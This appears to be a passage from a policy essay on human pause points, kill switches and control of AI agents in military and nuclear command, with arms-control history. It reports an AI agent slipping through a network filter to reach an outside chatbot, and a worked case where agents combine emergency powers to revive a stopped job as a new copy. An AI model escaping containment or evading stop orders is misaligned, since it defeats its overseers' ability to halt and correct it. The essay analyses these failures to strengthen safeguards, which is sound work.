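A rate limit caps how many acts an agent may carry out in a given time, and a scope limit caps how many machines or places it may affect. In the earlier model of escalation, two fast agents increased the force 38-fold in ten minutes. If one of them may act only once in that time, the force grows by 44%, because the other agent, though unlimited, has nothing new to respond to. The rate limit works only against an agent that merely responds, since a rival that attacks on its own initiative could attack ten times for each reply.

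A limit must also be able to block actions. Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not, because it was not connected to the system that sent orders. A limit should apply to the running total as well as to each action, because an agent can do great harm through many small steps.

A forced hold stops activity once an exchange passes a set speed or size, as a circuit breaker stops trading. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay suggests measuring escalation by the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Above a set level, AI systems would pause or scale back offensive action, but sensors would keep running so that commanders could still see what was happening. The essay proposes that treaties require this, but a state can put such a hold on its own agents without anyone else's consent.

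OpenAI uses a small version of a forced hold. A monitoring program follows an agent's work from start to finish, pauses the session if the agent seems to be getting around a limit, and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that closely monitoring its research models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them.

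On a battlefield, a hold works only as well as its measure of escalation. A measure based on the number of combatants or visible fronts would miss an intrusion into a missile-warning satellite, which could be more dangerous than many drone fights. Commanders who expect a hold may also rush to act before it begins, as critics of China's 2016 trading halts say traders did.

### What happens when nobody answers

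An order can treat silence or a lost link as an instruction to stand down. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. The company built it to halt model output if the system itself fails. Similarly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

Standing down is a much greater disadvantage in combat, because an enemy with a jammer could defeat any drone that gave up when it lost its link. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, notes that lost communications are one of the conditions in which autonomy is most useful, but also in which current AI models are most fragile and no person can step in. A possible compromise is to let a drone finish attacking a target that a person has chosen, within a set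 area and a few minutes, but forbid it to pick another. The satellite agent is an easier case, since it can stop acting abroad and keep protecting its own network.

Every list of options should include doing nothing, because in Sharon Weiner's survey experiment more people declined to launch when they could see that choice. A bare "do nothing" line may not be enough, because an officer knows she may have to defend her decision at an inquiry, where "nothing" can look like negligence. An entry such as "take no action abroad for one hour; expected harm, slower service in two provinces" lets her weigh waiting against the other options. But the estimate may be wrong, and a cautious staff could come to treat waiting as a way to avoid blame.

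The agent should also need confirmation from a second source before any serious act, and that source's errors should be independent of the first's. Such a check exposed the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how an enemy could mislead a military program by feeding it spoofed sensor data during an operation, or by corrupting its training data long before. The two sources must therefore have separate equipment, data and software.

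Requiring two sources to confirm an attack lets an enemy block the response by disabling either one. If each source catches 99% of attacks, both will catch about 98%, but no attack can be confirmed once the enemy disables one of them.

### Stopping, and timing the stop

Plans with partial versions let a leader order a limited response, or halt partway at a position the force can hold. In 1914 the Tsar asked for a partial mobilization and the Kaiser for a war on one front, but their generals told them the plans allowed neither. Staff must prepare partial versions as carefully as the full one, or they will not be usable. Partial versions can also tempt leaders to use force. In the survey about a war with Iran, adding a smaller nuclear strike to the list of options raised support for using nuclear weapons.

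Forces need to rehearse recall, preferably at night, with the usual people away and one communications channel broken. The Tsar could take back his first order because his chief of staff knew which telegraph office to ring and the clerks obeyed. If a force has never practised a recall, some units may ask for confirmation and others may never hear the order. Even a practised recall can go wrong if an enemy learns to forge it.

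Finally, operators should measure how long a stop takes. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a recent failure that shows why. On 20 September, an agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee confirmed seeing it within another three minutes. The automatic stop that should have followed failed, so staff shut down the training run manually about two and a half hours after the alert. Two days before the incident, California's governor had ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

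In November OpenAI announced that Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that each time a job asks for more output, the system checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if someone has marked it as stopped. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and the company is trying to eliminate it.

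The 35 seconds start at the decision to halt, so they don't include the time taken to notice the problem. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something suspicious, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule it out. Those two steps could take an hour. The halt also stops a model from writing more but doesn't undo what it has already done, and an agent that makes 300 small decisions a minute could complete 175 more in 35 seconds. For a military agent, the useful measurement is the time from its first wrong act to its last.

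A stop also has to reach every copy of an AI system. Stan notes that companies run large models across many data centres designed to have no single point of failure, and may not control all of them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) works through a small example by hand. A government has lawfully stopped a dangerous AI job, while five agents run the computing infrastructure under four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. No single power lets the job come back, but two of them together let the scheduling agent label the job critical and create a standby copy. The stop order covers only the copies that existed when the government issued it. Another agent, whose task is to keep critical services running, then starts the new copy.

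Of the 16 possible combinations of the four powers, 7 allow the job to return, even though an office reviewing only its own power would find nothing wrong. This example covers one design and doesn't show how often real systems have the flaw. Sahoo and Shenk propose a stop that takes effect by default when something fails, applies to successor copies, and requires proof of where each copy came from. Such a stop would sometimes block a legitimate restart.

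### Three safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

Soldiers can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) examines what happens when machines replace those soldiers. A drone that takes orders from a crewed fighter has no such independence. If machines also take over the layers of command above it, a single hacker, plotter or misaligned program near the top could take control of a decisive part of the force.

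Torges takes three safeguards from nuclear states, which have long had to manage overwhelming force controlled by a few people. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Codes prove who sent an order, and engineers harden the systems that carry it. Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach and keeps the machines from all sharing a weakness, so that a single breach causes only a partial disaster. Soundness of command checks the order itself, either by requiring more than one person to agree to commit the force or by letting those who receive the order refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

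Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their control against hackers and faulty machines. Soundness of command limits commanders' own power and usually can't be introduced without their agreement, so Torges expects resistance. This check is incomplete even in nuclear command, since an American president can order a launch without anyone's consent.

Soundness of command also protects pause points more than any other safeguard. In the wiped-server case, the minister's order was genuine, and containment would only have limited how many servers the agent could wipe. If a second official had needed to agree before the agent entered a foreign machine, somebody might have asked whose machine it was.

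Commanders can have practical reasons to object to a check on their orders. The second official may be asleep, dead or acting from political motives. A machine with permission to refuse illegal orders might refuse a lawful one because an enemy had fed it false evidence. It seems reasonable to require two people to approve acts against another state and one to approve acts that protect the owner's own network. A single person should always be able to stop an agent.

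An off-switch that reaches every agent is hard to reconcile with containment, because an enemy who captured it could disarm the country. The switch is less dangerous if it can stop agents but not redirect them, and if simple fixed protections take over when the agents stop.

### The satellite order, rewritten

With these rules applied, the one-line order for the satellite agent might become eight clauses.

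1. At any sign of attack, the agent records everything and wakes the duty officer.
2. Without asking, it may move traffic to spare satellites, change keys and cut off ground stations, but no more than one station an hour. Engineers must be able to undo each act within ten minutes.
3. If the duty officer orders it to prepare, it identifies the owner of the attacking machine and drafts options. It does not enter the machine.
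4. It acts abroad only if the duty commander and a foreign ministry official both order it to, after a second source with its own equipment and software has confirmed the attack. Each order covers one act against one machine and expires after 30 minutes.
5. Every request for a decision lists "no action abroad" and the expected cost of waiting an hour.
6. If nobody answers or the link fails, the agent keeps protecting the network under clause 2 and does nothing abroad.
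7. The permission in clause 2 expires after seven days unless an officer who has read the week's log renews it. If it expires, fixed filters protect the network.
8. The duty officer, the commander or the ministry official can stop the agent and every copy of it. Staff rehearse this monthly and record the time to its last command, which must be under a minute.

One night at 02:00, radio noise drowns out the signals of three satellites. The noise comes from a dish in a rival country that technicians left pointing the wrong way after maintenance. The rival also uses that dish to control its missile-warning satellites. A month later the same noise returns, this time as a deliberate attack. At 02:03 an intruder in one of the ground stations starts commanding a satellite to burn its fuel, and at 02:10 the intruder appears in a second station.

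| | Original order | Rewritten order |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 02:02: the agent breaks into the foreign station and shuts down the dish. The rival loses contact with its missile-warning satellites. | 02:01: the agent moves traffic to spare satellites. 02:40: the technicians turn the dish after a telephone call. |
| Real attack | 02:05: the agent disables the attacker's machines, ending the noise and the intrusion. | 02:04: the agent cuts off the first station. 02:18: the duty officer approves cutting off the second, too late for one satellite. 03:10: two officials approve action abroad, and the noise ends. |

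In the false alarm, a second source helps less than it did against the false missile alarms. Another agency's antennas confirm that the noise is real and comes from the dish, but two good sensors can agree about an event without showing whether anybody intended it. The duty officer waits because she can see from clause 5 that an hour's delay would do little harm beyond slowing video links, and the delay gives her time to have someone call the station.

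In the real attack, the rewritten order loses a satellite that the original would have saved. The limit of one station an hour forces the agent to ask before it cuts off a second, and the officer needs eight minutes to understand the request and agree. By then the satellite has too little fuel left to hold its orbit. A limit of two stations an hour would have saved it, but a false alarm could then take half the ground stations off the air. The people who write the order have to choose between these risks without knowing whether the next alarm will be real or false.

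### When the enemy knows the rules

A rival that learned of the limit would attack two stations at once from the start. It could also blind the second source to prevent confirmation. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay concedes that a forced hold might favour an aggressor who reaches his goals without triggering it. It suggests measures that detect subtler aggression and rules that still allow a proportionate defence, and it accepts that the defenders may lose some early fights. Accepting those losses would be hard for a small country whose capital is an hour's drive from the border.

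The satellite order reduces the problem because, apart from its cap on ground stations, it holds back only acts abroad. The ministry could also keep the exact thresholds secret and pay its own hackers to exploit the rules in exercises, but limits can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about them.

A hold may also begin at the worst moment. This is hard to avoid because the speed that triggers it is a sign of either a runaway exchange or a serious attack. Letting a person lift the hold early helps if she can tell which is happening, but she'll be under great pressure to lift it even if she can't.

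### The officer with a thousand requests

The people these rules rely on can become rubber stamps. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that people who must approve decisions at machine speed will keep up by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting whatever the AI suggests, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. They quote an officer who used Lavender, a program that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. He spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human". Another officer said that 36,000 more targets were always waiting. Reviewing that many would take one officer 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

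The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a similar point about Stanislav Petrov, who had one alarm to weigh in 1983 and time to doubt it. With a modern system, he might have faced dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. The center also considers an operator who must approve a thousand targets in a day, which allows about 29 seconds for each over an eight-hour shift without a break.

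Hill and Gerras conclude that requiring human approval throughout such a fight gives an illusion of control, and that weapons which kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their argument is persuasive for a large battle but weaker for the first night of a crisis, when an agent may propose only two or three acts against another state and each could determine whether a battle happens.

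An order can also protect the officer's time. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the agent should send her no more than six requests an hour. The rest should wait, and the agent should take no action abroad in the meantime. An enemy can still fill those six slots with decoys, so the ministry needs to pay a second officer to be on call, even on nights when nothing happens. Supervisors can test the officer by including a few requests she should refuse. Changing the agent's settings should require two people.

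### What makes waiting affordable

Suppose *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *M* the harm from answering a false one, and *D* the extra harm from answering a real attack late. If a delay would reveal the truth, waiting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *M* > *p* × *D*

When *p* is 0.9, waiting is better only if the harm from a mistaken response (*M*) is more than nine times the harm from a delay (*D*). Spare satellites and buried cables reduce *D* without changing *p* or *M*. If they cut *D* to a tenth, waiting is better whenever *M* is more than 0.9 times the original *D*.

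Missile submarines reduce *D* for a nuclear state because they survive an attack that destroys the silos. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that launch on warning can leave leaders only minutes, while other situations allow days or weeks. American doctrine requires nuclear command to be survivable and enduring. A president can risk waiting only if someone can still send the launch order after an attack, so the missiles are of limited use unless communications survive too.

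Spare capacity has an advantage over a forced hold because an enemy can't exploit it by learning that it exists. Knowing about it may even discourage an attack. But spare capacity is expensive, and a finance ministry will see that letting the agent retaliate is a cheaper way to protect twelve satellites.

No rule can preserve time for human judgment when people can't decide before the deadline and the loss is permanent. A ship's crew can't review each shot at a missile five seconds away. Designers can narrow the trigger and shorten the weapon's range, and the captain can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, but after that nobody can stop a mistaken shot in time. Planned space-based interceptors are a harder case, because they might leave an officer 20 seconds to decide and could hit a rocket over another country's territory. A government that builds them has to decide in advance whether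 it would rather let some missiles through or sometimes shoot down a satellite launcher.

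## Will a state keep a pause that its rival may not keep?

A government can write pauses into its own agents' orders without asking anyone, but whether it keeps them in a crisis depends partly on its rival. If officials expect the rival to attack during the delay, they have a reason to remove it. The rival can guess this and so has a reason to attack sooner.

### Two games, one pair of governments

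Suppose Red and Blue are nuclear-armed states in a crisis, and each can either pause for an hour or strike. The results in the tables are invented, and Red's comes first in each pair. Neither state loses anything if both pause, and each loses 50 if both strike.

In this table, 80% of a pausing side's weapons would survive a surprise attack.

| | Blue pauses | Blue strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Red pauses** | 0, 0 | −60, −36 |
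| **Red strikes** | −36, −60 | −50, −50 |

Each side prefers to pause if the other does, because striking brings retaliation from the weapons that survive. But if Red is sure that Blue will strike, Red loses a little less by striking too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will pause if it is assured that the other will.

In the next table, none of the pausing side's weapons would survive.

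| | Blue pauses | Blue strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Red pauses** | 0, 0 | −100, 20 |
| **Red strikes** | 20, −100 | −50, −50 |

The two states now face a prisoner's dilemma. Red does better by striking whether Blue strikes or pauses, and the same is true for Blue. Both therefore strike and each loses 50, although each would have preferred that both pause.

The two governments are no more hostile in the prisoner's dilemma than in the assurance game. Only their weapons have changed. If *s* is the share of weapons that would survive, the tables come from giving the striker 20 − 70*s* and the victim −100 + 50*s*. When everything survives, striking first gains nothing, and both sides lose 50 as in any other war. If Red thinks that Blue will pause with probability *q*, Red should pause when

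*q* > (50 − 50*s*) / (30 + 20*s*)

| Share of weapons that would survive | How sure Red must be that Blue will pause |
|---|---|
| 100% | Not at all |
| 80% | 22% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 40% | 79% |
| Under 29% | No level of confidence is enough |

Goodwill still matters, because it affects how likely each side thinks the other is to pause. But two governments that sincerely want peace can be in the prisoner's dilemma if their missiles are in the open. And a government that wants a war, as Copeland thinks Germany's did in 1914, would count the war as a gain, so the tables would not describe its choices.

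Blue's temptation to launch a strike depends on how many of Red's weapons would survive one. Red can therefore make Blue more willing to pause by basing its missiles at sea. If Red buys weapons that could destroy Blue's missiles in their silos, Blue has more reason to doubt that Red will pause, whatever Red promises.

Leaders' beliefs about the advantage of moving first matter more than its true size. By Van Evera's account, generals in 1914 overestimated the value of a short head start, so they acted as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma when they may have been in an assurance game.

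In cyber conflict, backups and spare satellites let a state respond after absorbing an attack, as submarines do in nuclear conflict. But a hidden way into a rival's network stops working once the rival finds it, so an attacker who waits may lose the weapon. This pushes cyber conflict towards the prisoner's dilemma. However, a country usually survives the loss of a network and will face the same rival again soon, so each side has a reason to keep a reputation for pausing.

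### What an inspector could not see

Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, inspectors could visit a base at short notice, choose a missile, and count its warheads. A pause in software is much harder to inspect, for three reasons.

A rival can't easily verify that the program still includes a pause. The program runs on secret networks, and a government that let a rival read the code would be showing it how to fool the system. Operators can also change the program quickly. Even if an inspector confirmed that the agent needs an officer's permission, operators might be able to remove that requirement the next day by changing one setting. By contrast, dismantling a missile silo takes months, and satellites can observe the work.

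A system with a human step can look the same from outside as one without it. If Blue's agent answers an intrusion after ten minutes, an officer may have spent that time studying the request, or the program may have a ten-minute timer. A rival can therefore hardly ever prove that a person reviewed a response. A reply after two seconds does show that nobody reviewed it, but the rival learns this only after the agent has acted.

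Some chips can produce a signed record of the program they are running, which would help with the problem of quick changes. But the inspecting side would have to trust the chip and the way it was installed, and the record could not reveal a second computer running a different program in the next building.

### What a government can show instead

A government can still show its rival the people who work with the software and their habits. Some kinds of evidence in the table would be harder to fake than others.

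| What a government can show | What a rival learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Who must approve which acts | Whether anyone follows them under pressure |
| Exercises with foreign observers | Whether staff can stop an agent, and how fast | How they behave when nobody is watching |
| Staffing | Whether enough trained officers are on duty at night | Whether the software waits for them |
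| Records of past incidents | What went wrong and who stopped it | Which incidents the government left out |
| Public doctrine and law | What the government has told its own officers and voters | Secret exceptions, and what the next leader will do |

Procedures and doctrine are the easiest evidence to fake. Staffing is better evidence, because few governments would pay for three shifts of officers for years just to mislead a rival. An incident record is convincing when it embarrasses the government that hands it over. If Red tells Blue that a Red agent ignored a stop order for two hours, Blue can be fairly sure that Red looks for such failures.

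Together these could raise Blue's estimate of the chance that Red will pause from perhaps 30% to 60%. By the formula, that is enough for Blue to keep its own pause if 60% of its weapons would survive an attack, but not if only 40% would. The evidence is therefore most useful to states whose forces are already fairly safe from attack.

### Telling a rival where the pause is

A state that reveals a pause can reassure its rival that a false alarm won't start a war, but the rival also learns how long it has to act and, as with the rewritten satellite order, which safeguards to attack.

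Soviet secrecy about Perimeter may have protected the system from sabotage, but it also kept the system from easing American leaders' worries about a hasty Soviet launch.

A government that has given up a pause to make a threat credible may want to tell its rival both that it will certainly fire and that it will never fire by mistake. These messages are compatible only if they concern different triggers. For example, a state could promise to wait while it has only sensor warnings, and to retaliate without fail once it has confirmed nuclear explosions on its soil.

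A state could sensibly reveal that a person decides, and that its forces would survive long enough for her to do so, while hiding who she is, where she sits and which second source she checks. This works well for a country with submarines at sea, but a country with a small force that an enemy could destroy in half an hour gives away more by admitting to a half-hour pause. Pakistan made a related objection at the United Nations in 2025, that a resolution on AI in nuclear command ignored differences in how much nuclear states disclose about their systems, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

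### Hotlines, warships and launch notices

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between the two leaders had taken many hours to arrive. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and the written messages gave translators time to work and leaders a text to reread before they answered.

The hotline helped on 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake, and an American aircraft carrier sent planes towards the scene. Soviet ships were following the American fleet and might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. The message reached Kosygin while the planes were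 still in the air, and he passed it to Egypt. Nobody knows what the Soviets would have done without it.

A channel is useless if one side will not answer. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence ministers. China declined, and its officials said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. The Chinese government seems to have treated the call as something it could withhold to show anger, which is understandable but a misuse of a safety device.

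Even a willing leader needs minutes to write a message and have it translated, which is too slow for a clash between cyber agents. A hotline could help leaders agree to switch the agents off, but it would not prevent the first exchanges.

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea covers behaviour before a crisis. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and several collided. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. Their officers also met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although improving relations probably helped.

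The agreement limited what ships did, not what they carried, so every captain could see whether the other side was complying. It could not stop a deliberate provocation. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships on purpose in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

Notices of missile launches are meant to prevent false alarms. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of planned launches that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other, and to report accidents that might look like an attack. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of any test of a long-range ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. This agreement is separate from New START, which expired early in 2026. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending these notices even though it had suspended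 New START.

In January 1995, Russian radar crews raised a false alarm over a Norwegian weather rocket. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the crews. If an AI agent checked every alarm against a shared list of notices, a notice would be less likely to get lost between offices, but an attacker would also have a reason to file a false one.

### What the nuclear states have promised

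On 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement provides for no inspections or penalties and doesn't define "control". But the two governments agree on very little about nuclear weapons, and each could have kept quiet about this decision.

France and Britain have made a broader statement. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December, takes note of both statements. It mentions none from Russia, and Russia does not appear to have made one. In the resolution, the Assembly itself demanded human control over the entire nuclear command system.

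| Statement | What people must control | Steps it covers | Nuclear-armed states that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Deciding and authorizing | United States, China |
| France and Britain | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Arguably everything from detecting to executing | France, Britain |
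| UN resolution, 2025 | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Everything from detecting to executing | None |

The Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, Russia argued that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. The resolution mentions benefits only for verifying disarmament and reducing risks, and those governments probably had other benefits in mind.

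American policy also became more hostile to international rules in general. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution on military uses of AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The call may help to establish an expectation, but the nine states that would have to act on it all boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

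### Fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Progress on conventional weapons has been slower still. In 2023 a UN committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Three years later the majority appears to have been about the same size, based on *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

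Such votes are not binding. Binding rules might come from the negotiations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In September 2026 American and Russian negotiators removed several safeguards from the draft text, according to a Washington Post report summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

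Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the November review conference open negotiations on a set of rules. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It left the instrument's legal status open and gave the parties until 2028. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", while campaigners quoted in the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) saw it as two more years of delay.

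The campaigners have the better case on timing, because governments would still need to ratify a text agreed in 2028, and drones that choose their own targets may be common by then. A majority of states could write a treaty in another forum without Russia and the United States, but theirs are two of the armies it is most meant for. Such a treaty would bind the states that join and might embarrass the others.

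### A line for AI accidents

The newest proposal resembles the 1971 promise to report accidents. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Days later President Trump and President Xi ended a summit in Washington without a formal agreement on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. This fits what happened in 2023, when China declined a call.

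On 10 November Bessent said the two countries planned to set up the channel. A week later it was still unclear who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Those details will decide whether the channel can protect a pause point. Suppose a Chinese agent escapes its operators and starts attacking an American port. If China sent a message within minutes saying "this is ours, we did not order it, and we are shutting it down," American officers would have a reason to hold their own agents back. Six hours later, the same message would come too late to do that. The United States would also have to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one.

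### Is the last decision enough?

A promise about the final launch decision does not cover the steps that lead up to it. Suppose one program combines the satellite and radar data and reports that an attack is almost certain. Another drafts and ranks three options, and the president, who has five minutes, picks the top one. A person has made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but he had no real pause point because he had little time and no independent information.

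Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms control organisation, makes this case in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She writes that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, and could shape how leaders interpret a warning. She thinks it isn't clear what human control means if leaders have to rely on AI to keep up. Kimball adds in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that speed could weaken oversight of both war plans and the decisions themselves. He quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's data analysis.

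The 2024 statement also doesn't apply to conventional or cyber operations. An agent that wipes a server carrying a rival's missile-warning data hasn't decided to use nuclear weapons, but it could make such a decision more likely.

The reply is that governments sign narrow promises and refuse broad ones. The votes partly support this. The United States and China accepted a sentence about the launch decision in 2024, and a year later neither voted for a resolution on human control of the whole system. But the American government had changed in between, and Britain and France voted against the resolution although their own statement is nearly as broad. They may object more to other countries writing the promise than to its breadth.

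A narrow promise can also be so easy to keep that it changes nothing. Neither the United States nor China is known to have wanted a machine to make the launch decision. Still, an officer who is told to connect a new program to the launch system can now cite her president's public statement, and a later government that abandoned it would have to explain why. The promise seems worth having as long as nobody treats the problem as solved.

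### Making "human control" mean something

In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies that put human control into practice, and to inform other governments about them where security allowed. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards". For the American and Chinese sentence, this might mean specifying that a leader will have a minimum number of minutes to decide, that an officer will see satellite and radar data before any program combines them, and that every list of options will include waiting. A rival could ask about each item and watch for it in exercises, though it could not verify all of them.

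Experts still disagree about when humans lose control. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", because AI is entering so many supporting tasks. His institute opened a centre on AI and security in 2026 and launched a forum on military AI that October. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France helped pay for the centre. This is a modest commitment, but Russia joined it after refusing most others.

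States can also examine their own systems without waiting for an agreement. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular check of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI, because older reviews were based on the assumption that systems behave as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately.

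Such a review makes sense whichever game a state is in, because a false alarm hurts the state that acts on it even if its rival never pauses. The findings would have to stay mostly secret, and a government could appoint reviewers who find nothing. But it could tell its rival that the review took place, who led it and how many faults it fixed, evidence of a kind that software inspections can't supply.

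Following the 1972 model of limiting conduct instead of programs, two states could also make a narrow promise to keep their AI agents out of each other's nuclear warning and command networks. The victim would sometimes detect a violation without inspecting anyone's code, and officers could meet every year to discuss suspicious cases, as the two navies did. The main obstacle is that intelligence services want to be inside those networks to learn whether an attack is coming, and an intruder who is only reading the data looks much like one preparing to wipe it.
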